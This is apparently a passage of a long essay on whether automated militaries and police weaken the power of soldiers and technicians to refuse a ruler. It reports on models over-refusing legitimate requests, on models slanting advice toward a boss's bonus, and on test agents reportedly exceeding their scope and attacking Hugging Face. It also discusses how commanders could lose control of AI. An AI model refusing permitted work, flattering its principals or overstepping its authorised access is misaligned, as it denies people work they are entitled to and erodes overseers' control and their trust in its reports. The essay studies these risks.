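Existing chat models vary widely in how often they refuse requests. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models for help with gaining power or reducing somebody else's. On average, the models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to gain power at another party's expense, and 41.3 per cent when that party was a whole society. Across all the power-related requests, the most compliant model refused only 1 per cent on average, and the least compliant refused 35 per cent. If military models varied as much, a ruler who disliked one model's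 refusals could look for another supplier.

Martorell and colleagues tested chat assistants with written requests, and a company that sells weapons might train its models very differently. They also sent each request to each model only once, so their results can't show whether several copies of one model would all refuse the same order.

A machine's refusal would not always help citizens either. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models from seven families to help people get around rules they had good reason to break, because the rules were unjust, absurd or imposed by authorities with no right to do so. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. A soldier who sympathises with protesters may let them through a cordon, but a machine with this tendency might refuse, even if the man who ordered the cordon had just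 seized power illegally.

### Could technicians become the new enforcers?

Even a heavily automated army would need people to build, repair and direct it, at least at first. If those people could refuse, soldiers' power to block a ruler's orders might pass to technicians instead of disappearing. Uncrewed weapons can still need many staff. The US Air Force said in 2011 that it needed about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, more than it needed for a mission by a piloted F-16.

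Air force technicians helped bring down Iran's government in February 1979. They rebelled at a base in Tehran and fought the Imperial Guard, and armed civilians joined them. Two days after the fighting began, the army declared itself neutral. But the technicians mattered mainly because they had weapons and a crowd on their side, not because the regime needed them to repair its aircraft.

A refusal to maintain equipment can take effect fairly quickly or much more slowly. In 2021 the American contractors who serviced Afghanistan's air force left with US troops. The share of its Black Hawk helicopters ready to fly fell from 77 per cent in May to 39 per cent in June, according to the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. Iran lost its American suppliers after the 1979 revolution but kept some of its F-14 fighters flying for decades, partly by stripping parts from others.

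A mechanics' strike that took even a month to have an effect would usually be too slow to stop a crackdown. Troops forced their way into central Beijing in one night in 1989, and the Soviet coup of 1991 was over in three days. Mechanics who walked out on the first morning would have made little difference to either, though a long strike could make years of repression hard to sustain. A strike by factory workers would take even longer to have an effect, because the army could keep using the weapons it already had.

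Operators and administrators could stop an order much faster, if they had the means to block it or shut the machines down. Their protection would depend on whether the ruler needed all of them to cooperate or just one. Suppose each of three administrators independently obeys with probability 0.6. If any one of them can launch the whole force, the order goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. If all three have to approve it, it goes ahead 22 per cent of the time.

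A ruler could also choose this small group even more carefully than Saddam Hussein chose his security services. A ruler who needed only fifty engineers could investigate each of them and make them all rich. The engineers might work hundreds of miles from a protest and never see whom the machines were attacking. A mechanic may service a drone in the morning without knowing what it will do that night, and so have no chance to refuse.

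Technicians might be harder to replace than ordinary soldiers, because a complicated control system can take years to understand, while many people can learn to carry a rifle in a few months. If most of the people who understood the system left together, the ruler might be unable to replace them. Engineers could also notice signs of a plot in a system's design and expose it before anyone deployed the weapons. While building such forces still takes many people, early exposure is probably a better safeguard than a strike after a coup has begun.

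Davidson and colleagues expect that safeguard to weaken as AI takes over design, manufacture and eventually physical work. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many people a mostly automated army would need, or how many would have to leave before it stopped working, so it's hard to say how long technicians could hold a veto. They would probably lose it gradually, much as soldiers do in the example, because each task machines took over would leave fewer people able to stop the rest.

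Their employers might gain power in the meantime. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own products to overthrow a government. He thinks this is partly because manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons and partly because several companies would have to conspire. A company that supplied most of an army's weapons, along with the AI that directed them, would face neither obstacle.

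If technicians did gain the soldiers' power to refuse a ruler's orders, they could use it for their own benefit, as Egypt's generals did after Mubarak fell. A few hundred technicians could bargain for money and privileges just as easily. Citizens could still hope that the technicians would refuse to help a tyrant, but most citizens would never have met any of them, and the tyrant would have chosen many of them himself.

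## How much military and police work do machines do now?

A ruler could replace an army with a few hundred technicians only if machines did nearly all of the army's work, and no country is close to that. Ukraine has probably automated the most. Its drones now cause most Russian casualties, and its ground robots make tens of thousands of trips a month. But people steer nearly all of these machines, and infantry still do most of the taking and holding of ground. Police forces have automated much less.

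### How many casualties do drones cause?

The most detailed recent count comes from Ukraine, one side in the war. Its Defence Ministry said on 27 October 2026 that Ukrainian drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). In September, drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian casualties counted by Ukraine's General Staff, or about 70 per cent. One of Latvia's intelligence services had estimated in January that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries (hirado.hu, *Ukrajnai háború*, 2026).

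Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge* (2026) gives a higher figure, with drones causing 96 per cent of Russian casualties in March. The ministry's monthly figures, which Censor.NET printed in *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026), show almost as many drone casualties in September as in March, when there were 33,989. The share fell because total casualties rose from roughly 35,400 to 46,230. The two totals probably count different things, since otherwise other weapons would have caused nearly ten times as many casualties in September as in March. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that drones make 95 per cent of strikes, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, but that is not a share of casualties, because a strike can hit a truck or an empty trench.

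Ukrainian units also have a reason to claim hits, because each one earns them points that they exchange for drones and other equipment. The ministry says it has video of every hit and checks it, which should catch invented hits, though a video often can't show how badly a soldier was hurt. The Kyiv Independent's *A grim record* (2026) lists casualty estimates among the hardest facts of the war to confirm, and Russia has published no official count since the war's early months. About 70 per cent looks like a sensible working figure for the share of Russian losses caused by drones. It doesn't show that machines choose whom to attack, because a person flew nearly every one of those drones.

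### Supplies, mines and assaults

The number of drone casualties had no clear upward trend during 2026. Trips by ground robots, by contrast, rose from 7,511 in January to 31,398 in October, according to Defence Ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority carried supplies. Small attack drones have made a strip up to 20 kilometres deep too dangerous for trucks, so armies need vehicles that are smaller and cheaper to lose. By July, Ukraine had contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots that year, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

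Robots have taken over much dangerous work in some places. TechRadar's *Look, no humans involved!* (2026) reports that in one Ukrainian corps's area, remote-controlled robots and their operators do roughly 60 per cent of mine clearance. They cleared more than 18 miles of routes, a job that would normally have taken two engineering companies several days. These claims come from the army itself. President Volodymyr Zelensky's claim that 22,000 robot missions had saved lives 22,000 times is harder to accept, because it assumes a soldier would have died on every mission.

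Assaults without infantry attract more attention. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry for the first time, and that its soldiers had surrendered. An analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) thought it was probably a small, secondary position. It may not have been the first such capture, since a Ukrainian brigade had made a similar claim in July 2025. In July 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Українські бійці провели штурм дронами та наземним роботом* (2026) reported that an assault regiment had used drones and a robot to destroy another position.

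The largest reported attempt seems to have failed. Russian sources say that 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacked near Lyman in late October 2026, and that Russian drones destroyed them. Eighteen of the robots reportedly carried a pair of grenade launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were rolling bombs. According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026), Ukrainian commanders had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, and it was unclear whether infantry had taken part. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russians won but notes that Ukraine is building tens of thousands of robots, so another attempt might get through.

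Ukraine's more successful operations have combined robots with soldiers. During Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive around Lyman that began in May 2026, robots scouted, laid and cleared mines, fired grenades, carried supplies and evacuated the wounded. Heavy drones dropped some of the robots behind Russian lines. The corps commander says his troops retook 277 square kilometres. Ryan (2026) argues in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* that the robots became part of an ordinary combined force and did not replace it.

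### Who picks the target?

A remotely piloted weapon needs a person to choose its target and guide it there. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Many weapons fall between the two, and the human veto depends on how late somebody can still refuse.

| Method of control | Who chooses the target | Last chance for a person to refuse |
|---|---|---|
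| Remote control | The pilot | Just before impact |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot, who then hands over the steering | When handing over, or later if the link holds |
| Autonomous search | Software, within an area that a person set | At launch, or later if the link holds |

Terminal guidance exists mainly because of jamming. A pilot watches the drone's camera and steers by radio, but often loses the signal as the drone nears its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on a screen and software flies the last stretch. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that this raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Crews that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. The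 report relied on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom had products to sell, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use.

In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features, out of about two million it produced that year, or one in 200. The share has probably grown a lot since, because a guidance module costs only $50 to $100, but there seems to be no reliable newer count. CSIS found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and attack a target by itself. That finding may be out of date, because Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for targets and choose among them.

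Similarly, some Ukrainian drones now seem to look for targets on their own after an operator guides them to an area, according to an expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. Such a drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon if nobody approves the attack. The expert expects armies to still need operators, because a drone that makes an error on a 200-kilometre flight could threaten civilians or its own side.

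Even when humans fly the drones remotely, their power to refuse orders can weaken if each pilot becomes more effective. Suppose a commander wants 100 hits in a day and each pilot can fly ten drones in that time. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, the commander needs about 667 flights and 67 pilots. At 75 per cent, that falls to about 133 flights and 14 pilots. Each pilot can still refuse, but it is much easier to find 14 willing pilots than 67.

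### What are the United States and China buying?

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. This was apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The comparison makes the growth look larger than it is, because the request groups the Pentagon's spending on uncrewed systems under one heading, as an official told Task & Purpose, a military news site. "Autonomous" also describes the spending only loosely, since the money would pay to train drone operators, build a supply network for drones and protect bases against enemy ones, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026).

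Congress has so far supported only a small part of the request. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows $1 billion in the regular budget and says the Pentagon hoped to get the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. By September, the House and the committees that had acted had backed the $1 billion. In November, Senate appropriators proposed an additional $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If this comes on top of the first billion, the group would get about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reported that lawmakers had not advanced the reconciliation package by then.

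Turning money into weapons also takes time. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field vast numbers of cheap drones to counter China. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the plan stalled for lack of steady funding and a permanent home, until the Pentagon folded it into the new group in late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier one-off package of defence money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

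China publishes no comparable budget, so outsiders rely on parades, state media and contract notices. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed four-legged robots, uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found more than 2,800 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Parades and contract notices can show that the army has or wants a machine, but not how many units have it or whether it chooses its own targets. The evidence that China can make drones in huge numbers is much stronger, since its companies dominate the civilian drone market and supply many of the drone parts that both sides use in Ukraine.

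### Police robots and lists of suspects

Police use machines mostly for observation. Chula Vista, California, has sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. A pilot at a police building flies the drone, which often arrives before a patrol car and streams video to the officers on their way. WIRED reporters examined nearly 10,000 of these flights, made from 2021 to 2023. The department says the video sometimes shows that no officer needs to go. Officers still have to make any arrests.

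Patrol robots have been less useful. In 2023 New York's police began a trial of a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station. It couldn't climb stairs and an officer went with it, so it saved little labour. The police retired it after a few months. In Wenzhou, China, a ball-shaped robot has patrolled alongside police. Its maker says it can fire nets and chase suspects, but there is little evidence that police rely on it to catch anyone.

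Armed police robots are rare, and people have controlled the known ones. In 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. The same year, the Associated Press reported that Israel had installed robotic guns at two sites in the occupied West Bank, one overlooking a refugee camp. The guns use AI to track people and can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Their maker says a person decides when to shoot. The guns let a few soldiers behind a wall do some of the crowd control that used to put a line of soldiers within range of thrown stones.

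Haiti's government has gone further, and since March 2025 its task force, which includes foreign contractors, has used small explosive drones against gangs in Port-au-Prince. The drones have killed hundreds of people, according to the United Nations, and a strike in September 2025 killed at least eight children. The gangs still held most of the city at the end of the year. The campaign shows that a government with a weak police force can use drones to kill many people inside its own borders with few personnel, but can't take back a neighbourhood this way.

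Police use AI more to pick out people than to physically detain them. London's Metropolitan Police credits live facial recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, from scans of more than three million faces. Officers decide whether to stop each person the software matches to a watchlist. In 2013, Chicago's police tried using a list of 426 people whom a model rated as likely to be involved in shootings. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that these people were no more likely to be shot than a comparison group, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers may have been using the list to find suspects after a crime.

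The most extreme known case is in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government interned large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. A system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from checkpoints, phones and official files to flag people as suspicious. In one week in June 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people, according to leaked documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 under criminal detention.

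Software helped choose these people, but the government still needed many police and guards to detain them. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted advertisements for about 90,000 security jobs in Xinjiang in the year from August 2016, many times the number in earlier years. Hiring rose as the government automated the choice of suspects, because a longer list of people to detain makes more work for police and guards. Officers could still refuse to make an arrest, but automation gave them less say over who was on the list.

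### How many people does a machine need?

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told The Economist that his units make up 2 per cent of the armed forces and cause more than a third of Russian losses, according to Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026). If that's true, each person in those units accounts for about 25 times as many casualties as each person elsewhere. But the comparison overstates the drone units' advantage, because most other soldiers have jobs such as holding trenches, driving, repairing vehicles or treating the wounded. The other 98 per cent also includes drone crews in many ordinary brigades.

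Figures for how many people each machine needs are scarce. An attack drone in Ukraine usually has a crew of at least two: one person flies it and another prepares explosives or watches the map. That is far fewer than the Predator's 168, but the Predator figure includes maintenance and analysis, and the Ukrainian one doesn't. Software may reduce crews further. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Ukrainian unit coordinating its drones with software from the company Swarmer needed three people for a mission that would otherwise have taken nine.

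Ground robots still need close attention. Their operators see through a camera near the ground and usually rely on someone flying a drone overhead to guide them. The Defence Ministry says it still needs trained operators even as it buys more robots. Other people repair the machines, charge batteries, plan routes and change the software whenever the enemy finds a new way to jam the robots.

Analysts may be easier to replace. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian platform that processes intercepted Russian messages, says its AI does 99 per cent of the work of transcribing and interpreting them. That is the company's own figure, and a single misread message can matter more than a thousand correct ones. But computers clearly do much of the listening and sorting that once required large staffs.

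Infantry remain necessary because drones work badly in many of the places where wars are fought. Drones can hold a field by killing anyone who crosses it, and *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line increasingly held by machines because Ukraine is short of men. But people still have to search the cellars of a captured village, tell civilians from soldiers in civilian clothes, and guard prisoners.

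People also carry out nearly all arrests and run nearly all prisons. A police officer making an arrest has to find the right person in a building and handcuff him without killing him, even if he struggles. Cameras and electronic locks let fewer guards watch more prisoners, but guards still have to search cells, break up fights and take sick people to hospital. Governments occupying hostile territory need even more people. The US Army and Marine Corps' 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested at least 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 20,000 for a city of a million. The evidence for that ratio is thin, but no army has shown that it can use robots to manage with a small fraction of that number.

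### Which refusals still matter?

Enforcers have lost some of their power to prevent remote killing by refusing to take part, because a commander needs fewer willing people for each casualty and those people are safer. In 1917 many French soldiers refused to join further attacks, largely because they expected to die in them for nothing. An operator steering a robot from a shelter has much less reason to refuse to protect himself, although he may still object to what he has to do.

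Quiet refusal has probably become harder too. A rifleman can miss on purpose, and his officer may never know. Ukraine's system records each drone hit on video and rewards the highest-scoring crews. Ukraine uses it to fight an invader, but a government could use the same records at home to identify pilots who keep missing protesters. A pilot could still blame jamming or a bad battery, but the government could check his excuse against other crews' records.

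Remote control still preserves more of the veto than the word "unmanned" implies. If Ukraine's drone pilots stopped work tomorrow, most of its drones would be useless. Pilots also often see the people they attack clearly, unlike an artillery crew firing from miles away. With autonomous search, pilots would no longer see those people before an attack. The evidence from Ukraine suggests that armies are starting to use it, mainly because jamming gives them a strong military reason to. In the earlier example with ten units, today's drones would still mostly count as human units, but much smaller ones.

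Soldiers and police can still block arrests, detention and occupation by refusing to carry them out, and machines have hardly weakened this power. Iran's rulers used armed men to put down the protests of January 2026, and Xinjiang's officials hired tens of thousands of people to act against those flagged by their software. If enough of these people had refused, no machine available at the time could have done their jobs.

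But a ruler may not need to do all of those jobs. He could use drones to kill the organisers of a protest and rely on fear to keep everyone else at home. If he no longer needed the survivors' work or taxes, he would have less reason to avoid such killing, so citizens could lose protection even while arrest remained hard to automate.

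## If machines do the fighting, who is really in command?

A ruler who uses drones to frighten people into staying at home has to control the drones. A government that wants to tax or overrule an AI company needs forces that work without the company's permission. So the "guns" objection holds only if humans keep control of AI systems and governments keep the power to overrule AI companies. Either condition could fail even if no machine ever rebels.

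### Would aligned AI leave its commanders in charge?

Davidson thinks control of the military and police would keep humans politically powerful. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps dozens of people control the organisations that matter. None of them wants to lose everything. If AI were aligned, they could ask truthful AI assistants, far more capable than any human adviser, whether their plans would end in disaster. If competition were pushing them towards disaster, they could negotiate, and cheating would be less attractive because they would deal with each other repeatedly.

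Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence to a small group of owners, executives and officials. But he guesses that a scenario where alignment is solved and everyone still loses influence is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also expects that a slow process would give people time to notice and respond.

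He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. There is some support for this in military history. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. A machine might have decided better. But the "guns" objection is about who can overrule a decision, and people might be unable to overrule the machines even if the machines made excellent decisions.

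Jan Kulveit replied in the comments by first asking what "aligned" meant. In a modest sense, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. In a far more ambitious sense, it acts on what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Kulveit agreed with Davidson about AI aligned in the ambitious sense. But he considered the modest sense fairly common, and thought people could lose power to AI aligned in that sense.

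His main reason was that a government's AI systems would serve the institution and its interests, not the people nominally in charge of it. He doubted that dozens of people really control large states and companies. The person at the top is often closer to the institution's servant, as with a king in whose name officials collect taxes that he has little say over. (Another commenter objected that kings gave up power because rebels beat or threatened them, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence.)

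Kulveit then described two possibilities for the United States. If the government's AI systems serve the state in general, humans will end up approving whatever the machines have worked out. If they serve the president personally, the republic will become a dictatorship, though he expected citizens and the rest of the state to fight that.

Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. A fairly good answer to the second question is that institutions often reward something other than their official purpose. A police force that exists to keep people safe may promote officers for making arrests, and an AI that learned from the force's approval would learn to produce arrests.

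The first question is harder for Kulveit. A commenter who seems to be another of the paper's authors suggested that some leaders would knowingly give up control in exchange for a century of wealth and power before their AI took over. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously right. Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own view by imagining around twenty AI companies, several rival blocs, and hundreds of powerful people who didn't expect to die and preferred AI that flattered them to AI that warned them. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

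Davidson's argument is strongest for a dictator or company founder who can personally change what the systems do, since it's hard to see why such a person would let themselves lose control. Kulveit's is strongest for a democracy, where laws, colleagues and rival agencies limit what any one official can change. These limits make it harder for one person to seize power, but also for anyone to take control back from machines.

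Kulveit's two possibilities leave out a third, in which AI systems answer to the president, the courts and the legislature, each within its legal limits, as officials do now. Humans would still have real power, provided they could tell what the systems were doing and stop them.

### How could a commander lose control but keep his rank?

A law can keep humans formally in command indefinitely, but effective control also requires time, independent information and a willingness to disagree. Machines can take all of these away even if they obey every order.

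In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board found in 2005 that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software because they would need to in a heavy missile attack. The soldiers had the authority to hold their fire, but they had little time to use it and no strong reason to.

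A machine can also make more recommendations than people have time to check. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had identified up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently.

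One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or between six and seven weeks for 50 analysts working eight hours every day. An army could manage that. So if the officers' account is accurate, their commanders lost effective control largely because they chose to move fast. But an army that chooses targets in seconds won't wait seven weeks, and its commanders may come to see any serious review as a military weakness.

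More time helps little if the commander has no independent information. Suppose a president asks whether his drones killed unarmed protesters, and the system that chose the targets also sorts the video and writes the report. He has the power to dismiss his generals but no easy way to find out whether he should. By contrast, Stanislav Petrov had other information in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system warned that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed no missiles. If one program had combined the satellite and radar data into a single warning, he would have had less evidence to judge it by.

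Davidson's truthful assistants would solve this problem if leaders could tell which assistants were truthful. He notes this difficulty when he imagines two countries trying to make a deal. One country's AI can't confirm that the other's will honor the deal without inspecting how it was built, and neither country will allow that. Checks should be easier within one government, which can open its own systems to inspection and buy from several suppliers. But its leaders would have to want to hear bad news. An experiment by So and Imas, in which models shifted their budget advice when their boss's bonus was at stake, suggests that some systems may slant what they tell their boss.

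Even a commander with time and information may defer to the machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested this on more than 500 people in two experiments. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians, including children.

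After each choice, a robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their minds. The robot's responses were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

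These people were not soldiers, and the images went by so quickly that they had good reason to doubt themselves. Training may also help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew the most.

But better machines will make deference more reasonable. Suppose an officer identifies targets correctly 80 per cent of the time, a machine does so 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the machine will be right in 19 of those. A sensible officer who knows this will follow the machine whenever they disagree, so her review will catch none of its mistakes. She can do better only if she has information that the machine lacks, such as what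 her government may lawfully order.

All of this assumes that the machines at least try to do what people tell them, and they don't always. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, AI agents that the company was testing in July 2026 probably went beyond their authorised scope and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Why wouldn't armies slow down?

A government that saw these dangers could insist on slower decisions and more human review, but it might then lose a war to rivals that didn't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that removing AI from a military would eventually endanger the country, because a modern force without it would be outmatched. Humans could lose control without anyone seizing power, as officials made many small, sensible-looking decisions to save time or money and people gradually lost the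 skills they needed to take over again. A president could still have the legal right to switch off the country's air defences, but would hardly ever do so if it invited an attack.

A simple calculation shows why a cautious government might still give up human review. Let *s* be the extra chance of defeat if only its rival drops review, and *L* the cost of defeat. Let *p* be the chance that dropping review makes it lose control of its own forces, and *K* the cost of that. It is better off dropping review when

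*sL* > *pK*.

Suppose the government thinks losing control would be five times as bad as defeat, and that keeping review would raise its chance of defeat by 20 percentage points. It will drop review if it thinks doing so adds less than a 4 per cent risk of losing control. If its rival reasons the same way, both sides run that risk without gaining an advantage.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. They compare this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The 4 per cent risk in the example is more than 13,000 times as high.

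The calculation treats the rival's choice as fixed, and Davidson would object that governments can bargain. There is some evidence for this. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons are an unusually easy case, because a government whose submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack loses little by giving a human a few minutes to decide. A government whose drones have to react to other drones has more to lose by waiting, and it can't easily check whether its rival's drones are waiting too.

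*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, accepts that military advantage will tempt people to give AI more control, but denies that they have to give in. Hendrycks and colleagues also think people can resist. They want armies to integrate AI into command carefully and keep meaningful human control, and they expect states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. So the argument that armies can't give up AI is a forecast of pressure to hand over control, not proof that human control will disappear. Nobody has yet seen a large army try to do without AI altogether, but in 2026 the United States tried to remove one company's AI from its military during a war.

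### What did Anthropic refuse, and how did the government respond?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company let the military use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. But it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said Claude wasn't ready to be used safely for either, according to the judge's summary in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

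In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. That month US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic raised concerns about an overseas operation, which media reports identified as Maduro's capture, and defence officials began to doubt that Claude would work when they needed it. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused two days later. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

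In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department had threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its restrictions. The Act lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because the department would be treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

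The government chose to exclude Anthropic. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter was narrower, applying only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

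Removing Claude took time. The Pentagon used it to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move to other suppliers was nearly complete.

### How did the courts rule?

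The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin found that it didn't cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She called the government's written record "slim" and found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech because it wanted to make a public example of the company.

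The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one.

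The decision depended largely on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse tasks. He accepted that its motives were noble but considered them irrelevant. Claude had already refused some requests from government users. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought officials could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the free speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy.

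Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions. She wrote that under the ruling, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

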